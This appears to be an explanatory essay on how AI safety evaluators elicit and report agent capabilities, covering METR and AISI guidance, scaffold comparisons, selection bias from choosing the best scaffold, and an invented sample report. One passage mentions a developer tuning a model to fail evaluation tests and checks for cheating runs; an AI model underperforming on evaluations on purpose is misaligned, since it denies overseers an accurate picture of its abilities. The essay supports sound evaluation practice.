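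METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines (METR, 2024) for measuring more than a model's default performance. First, people may steal or download a model and then retrain or modify it. Second, even if nobody can do that, many users of a widely used model will try clever prompts and tools, and evaluators can't easily predict the best result. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's particular tests, which is harder to get away with if the evaluation includes serious efforts to improve the model's performance.

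### How evaluators prepare a model

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators divide the tasks into a development set for trying improvements and a test set for the final score. They start with the best scaffold available, look at why the model fails, and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | METR's example | What happens on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits without checking its answer, with plenty of tokens left | Evaluators fix the problem or count the run as a success |
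| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | The failure stands |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Evaluators fix it as if it were spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and let later failures stand |

A failure is spurious if it could be fixed by a simple correction that would work on almost any task, such as the reminder "check your work before you finish." METR treats needing a hint about a particular task as a real limitation, so its best-prepared score can include general advice but shouldn't include task hints.

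Model B's failure to test edge cases would probably count as spurious too, since one sentence fixes it. Treating it as spurious makes sense when estimating what B could do with a skilled user, but a score with the failure corrected would no longer be unaided. Counting failed runs as successes goes further, because the score then includes passes that never happened. A report should state how many runs were counted this way.

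When METR published these guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. Its later practice follows the same outline. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then does six runs of each task in a separate, larger test set. It also checks for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens.

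*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the institute's checklist for the same kind of work. Researchers should establish a baseline, run a pilot, keep test data out of the preparation, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. They should also try every prompting technique that could improve performance.

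AISI uses these experiments to estimate what different attackers could achieve, since attackers vary in technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. An amateur working for a weekend would get different results from a model than a well-funded criminal group would. A model therefore has no single best-prepared score, and an evaluator has to state whose preparation the test imitates.

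*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), newer guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score, with no task in more than one set. The guidance comes from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Agentic evaluations are formally outside its scope, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

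Those percentages suit large collections of questions better than they suit most agentic benchmarks. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, 20% to 30% would leave 18 to 27 tasks for the final score. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error would be 10 to 12 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. An evaluator with few tasks could therefore tune on a different benchmark of the same kind and keep all of this one for the final score.

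### Do commercial scaffolds bring out more?

Companies put a lot of work into scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, so an evaluator might expect them to give the highest scores. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

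METR's ReAct scaffold is a simple loop of the kind that Starace tested. In METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts, which include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR found no clear advantage for the products. It resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

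Some transcripts suggest how a product's design could lower an agent's score in a test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Companies build these scaffolds mainly for people who check in on the agent's work, but METR's agents work alone.

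METR acknowledges that its versions of the two products had rough edges and that a model trained specifically for Codex might have done better there than GPT-5. A shortage of tokens is less likely to explain the result, at least for Claude Code, because raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed it. METR also compared each product with a strong scaffold, since preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

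This result means that evaluators can't find the best preparation just by picking a famous product. It doesn't show that scaffolds are interchangeable, since other comparisons have found large differences between them.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026, using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

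The regression is probably biased in favour of scaffolds. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the analysis could fit each scaffold's effect to that benchmark, but it had to fit a single effect for each model across all benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues also had no data to separate the effect of prompts from that of tools or memory, so their result does not estimate how much strategy text contributes.

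Earlier research expressed such gains as how much more training computation a developer would have needed to improve the model equally. Davidson and colleagues made such estimates in 2023. In Gundlach and colleagues' summary, some techniques were worth 10 to 100 times the training computation, and one agent scaffold about 10 times. AISI cites a range of 5 to 20 times for elicitation. These figures explain why safety evaluators took scaffolds seriously, but they can't be converted into percentage points for a current agent.

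### The evaluators' effort

One objection to best-prepared scores is that they partly measure the evaluators' effort. If a team spends three weeks improving model A's scaffold and an afternoon on model B's, A's higher score may reflect only the extra work. A developer may also try harder when it wants a high score to advertise than when a high score would require it to add safeguards.

METR's guidelines address the second problem. Under them, evaluators shouldn't choose which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the score. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then test that declaration by trying to beat the score.

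The score still depends on effort, but so does an attacker's success, so the objection is a reason to state how much preparation went into the score. Models being compared should each get the same budget.

### Picking the best of ten

Luck, as well as effort, can raise a best-prepared score. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that anyone measuring a system's maximum capability run each model in several scaffolds and take the best result. If the evaluator reports the best scaffold's score on the same tasks used to choose it, that score will tend to be too high.

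Take ten scaffolds that are all equally good, so that a model would pass 50% of all possible tasks in any of them. The evaluator tries each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The expected best score is therefore

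50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 57.7%.

The highest-scoring scaffold seems to have added almost 8 points, although it is no better than the other nine. This error grows with the number of scaffolds tried and shrinks with the number of tasks.

| Equally good scaffolds tried | Expected best score on 100 tasks (%) | Expected best score on 500 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 52.6 |
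| 10 | 57.7 | 53.4 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 54.2 |

The errors are rarely independent, because the scaffolds usually run on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all ten scores without giving any scaffold an advantage. If each pair of scaffolds has different outcomes on 20% of tasks, their scores have a correlation of 0.6, and the expected best score falls to about 55%, which is still a 5-point gain from chance alone.

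Choosing the best scaffold separately for each task inflates the score far more. If each of ten scaffolds has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the chance that at least one solves a given task is 99.9%. A user who doesn't know in advance which scaffold will work, and can't check the answers, would still succeed only half the time.

Overestimates are a problem even for a safety evaluator who considers them less harmful than underestimates, because they affect models unequally. A model tested in ten scaffolds will look more dangerous than an equally capable one tested in two. Overestimates also undermine the usual reading of a best-prepared score as a lower bound. If the model got 58% partly by luck, nobody can conclude that it is capable of at least 58%.

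The remedy, as with choosing advice, is to pick the scaffold on development tasks and report its score on new ones. In the example, the winning scaffold would then average 50% on the new tasks. The evaluator can't try an eleventh scaffold after seeing that score, because the new tasks would then have become development tasks.

A small development set can fail to identify the best scaffold. Suppose one of ten scaffolds has a true score of 55% and the other nine have 50%. With independent errors, the best scaffold would come first only about a third of the time on 100 development tasks, and about two-thirds of the time on 400. The final score would still be an unbiased estimate for whichever scaffold was chosen.

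### Two scores and the gap between them

An evaluator can serve both kinds of reader by publishing three numbers that support different claims: a score with interface help only, a score with a stated preparation budget, and the difference between the two.

| Figure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interface help only | How often the model finds and carries out an approach of its own | What it could do with good advice |
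| Stated preparation budget | What someone with similar skill, time and money could get from the model | Whether a better team would get more |
| Gap | How much this preparation added for this model | How much other preparation would add |

A small gap between the unaided and best-prepared scores can mean that the model already works well alone, as A does, or that the evaluators gave it poor advice. A low unaided score with a small gap is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The evidence is stronger if the same preparation helped similar models, or if a second team tried and failed to raise the best-prepared score.

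If the preparation also changed the tools or the memory, the report needs a third score, with those changes but without the strategy text.

#### A completed report

The following report is invented. It describes model B on a new set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often B repairs faults without advice on method, and with a modest amount of preparation |
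| Model | B, version of 2 March, high reasoning effort, developer's own service |
| Development tasks | 100 tasks from three projects |
| Test tasks | 400 tasks from the other nine projects, one run per task with each prompt |
| Scaffold | File viewer, editor and command line; no internet; no stored notes; 2 million tokens per run |
| Interface help | Action format, submission command, warning not to edit the tests; full text attached |
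| Strategy text | "Reproduce the bug before you edit the code. Then test edge cases." |
| Preparation budget | One engineer for 40 hours; six versions of the advice, each tried on all development tasks; $1,200 of model use |
| **Score with interface help only** | **40% (160 of 400), 95% interval 35% to 45%** |
| **Score after preparation** | **59% (236 of 400), 95% interval 54% to 64%** |
| **Gap** | **19 points, 95% interval 14 to 24** |
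| Irrelevant text of equal length | 41% (164 of 400) |
| Best score on development tasks | 64% |
| Runs that tested an edge case | 36% with interface help only, 91% after preparation |
| Runs that hit the token limit | 3% with interface help only, 4% after preparation |
| Corrections | Nine runs repeated after the container crashed; no failed run counted as a success |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning, extra tools, several attempts per task |
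| Cost of the test | 1,200 runs, $2,400 |

The interval for the gap uses the paired formula given earlier. B passed 100 tasks only with the advice and 24 only without it, so its results differed on 31% of tasks and the standard error is √((0.31 − 0.19²)/400), or 2.6 points. All the intervals are probably a little too narrow, because tasks from the same project are similar.

The figure to quote is the 59% scored on the test tasks, whatever caused the drop from 64% on the development tasks. Picking the luckiest of six versions could easily explain a drop of this size. The advice could also have suited the three development projects particularly well, or their tasks could have been easier.

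A team that gives B only bug reports should expect it to repair about 40% of similar faults, or about 59% if the team adds two sentences of advice. The tools and budget were the same in both cases, and adding irrelevant text made almost no difference, so the 19-point gap comes from the content of the advice. A safety evaluator should be cautious about treating 59% as B's limit, because many other approaches remain untested.

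### What existing guidance asks for

Some of these entries already appear in proposals for disclosing scaffolds. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark entry to include a "Harness Card" with seven parts: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card covers time limits, the tool list, how the scaffold shortens old history, its retry rules, and any checks on the output.

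The card has no field for the wording of the prompt or for any strategy text. An evaluator would have to state whether the agent has persistent memory, but not what the memory contains. Two teams could therefore fill in identical cards even if one used the bare prompt and the other used the longer prompt that raised B's score by 20 points. Adding fields for the full prompt, the strategy text within it, and the source of any lessons section would solve this.

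Besides the card, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds and reporting how often the models' ranking changes. This design would measure the effect of strategy text directly if the scaffolds differed only in that text, but the proposal lets the evaluator choose how they differ.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist comes from the paper by Zhu, Jin and colleagues that tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench. Under its standard, only agents with the tested ability should pass. This applies indirectly to prompts, because it rules out a benchmark prompt that supplies the ability. But the checklist is for people who build benchmarks, and they can't control what an evaluator later adds to the prompt, so evaluators need a companion to it.

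The US government's guidance is at an earlier stage. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers language models and agents, and its voluntary practices deal with choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

The International Network's guidance, which builds on that draft, says evaluators should keep the prompt templates and complete logs of what the model read and wrote. They should also document every prompt change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they discarded. These records would show most of the preparation budget and the number of versions tried, which readers need to judge the selection effect.

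The Network also says that evaluators should always mark different models' work in the same way, but that how far they standardize the prompt depends on whether they want to compare models or find out what one model can do. It doesn't recommend a score for each purpose or ask evaluators to separate strategy text from interface help, so a team could follow the guidance completely and still publish only the score after preparation.

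### Cost and secret prompts

Running every test task twice often adds only a little to the cost. Zhang and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and scaffold in 1,800 runs for $215.79, about 12 cents per run. In the invented report, the runs with only interface help cost $800, while the preparation cost $1,200 and took an engineer a week.

Some benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-3, are much more expensive. Evaluations can also be slow, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs. In such cases, the evaluator can run the unaided condition on a random sample of the test tasks. With 100 of the 400 tasks in the invented report, the standard error of the gap would double to about 5 points. A sample of that size could miss a small effect of the advice, but it would still show that a gap of 19 points is real.

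Companies may also refuse to publish their prompts because competitors could copy them. Safety evaluators have a better reason to keep prompts secret, since a prompt that makes a model more reliable at breaking into computer systems would help criminals.

The company can publish the score with only interface help without exposing the secret advice. It can also publish the gap between that score and the best-prepared score, and say how much of the prompt is general habits, domain strategy or task hints without quoting any of it. An outside auditor could read the full prompt in confidence and check the classification. When evaluators can't release all their transcripts, CAISI suggests sharing those for a representative set of tasks, or at least the test configuration and the method of reviewing the runs. If the prompt is secret, the evaluator would also have to remove the strategy text from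 any transcripts before releasing them.

Outsiders often can't measure the unaided score, because a finished product may not let them switch off its built-in prompt. If the company won't test the model without the prompt, its published score is for the whole product, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the prompt.
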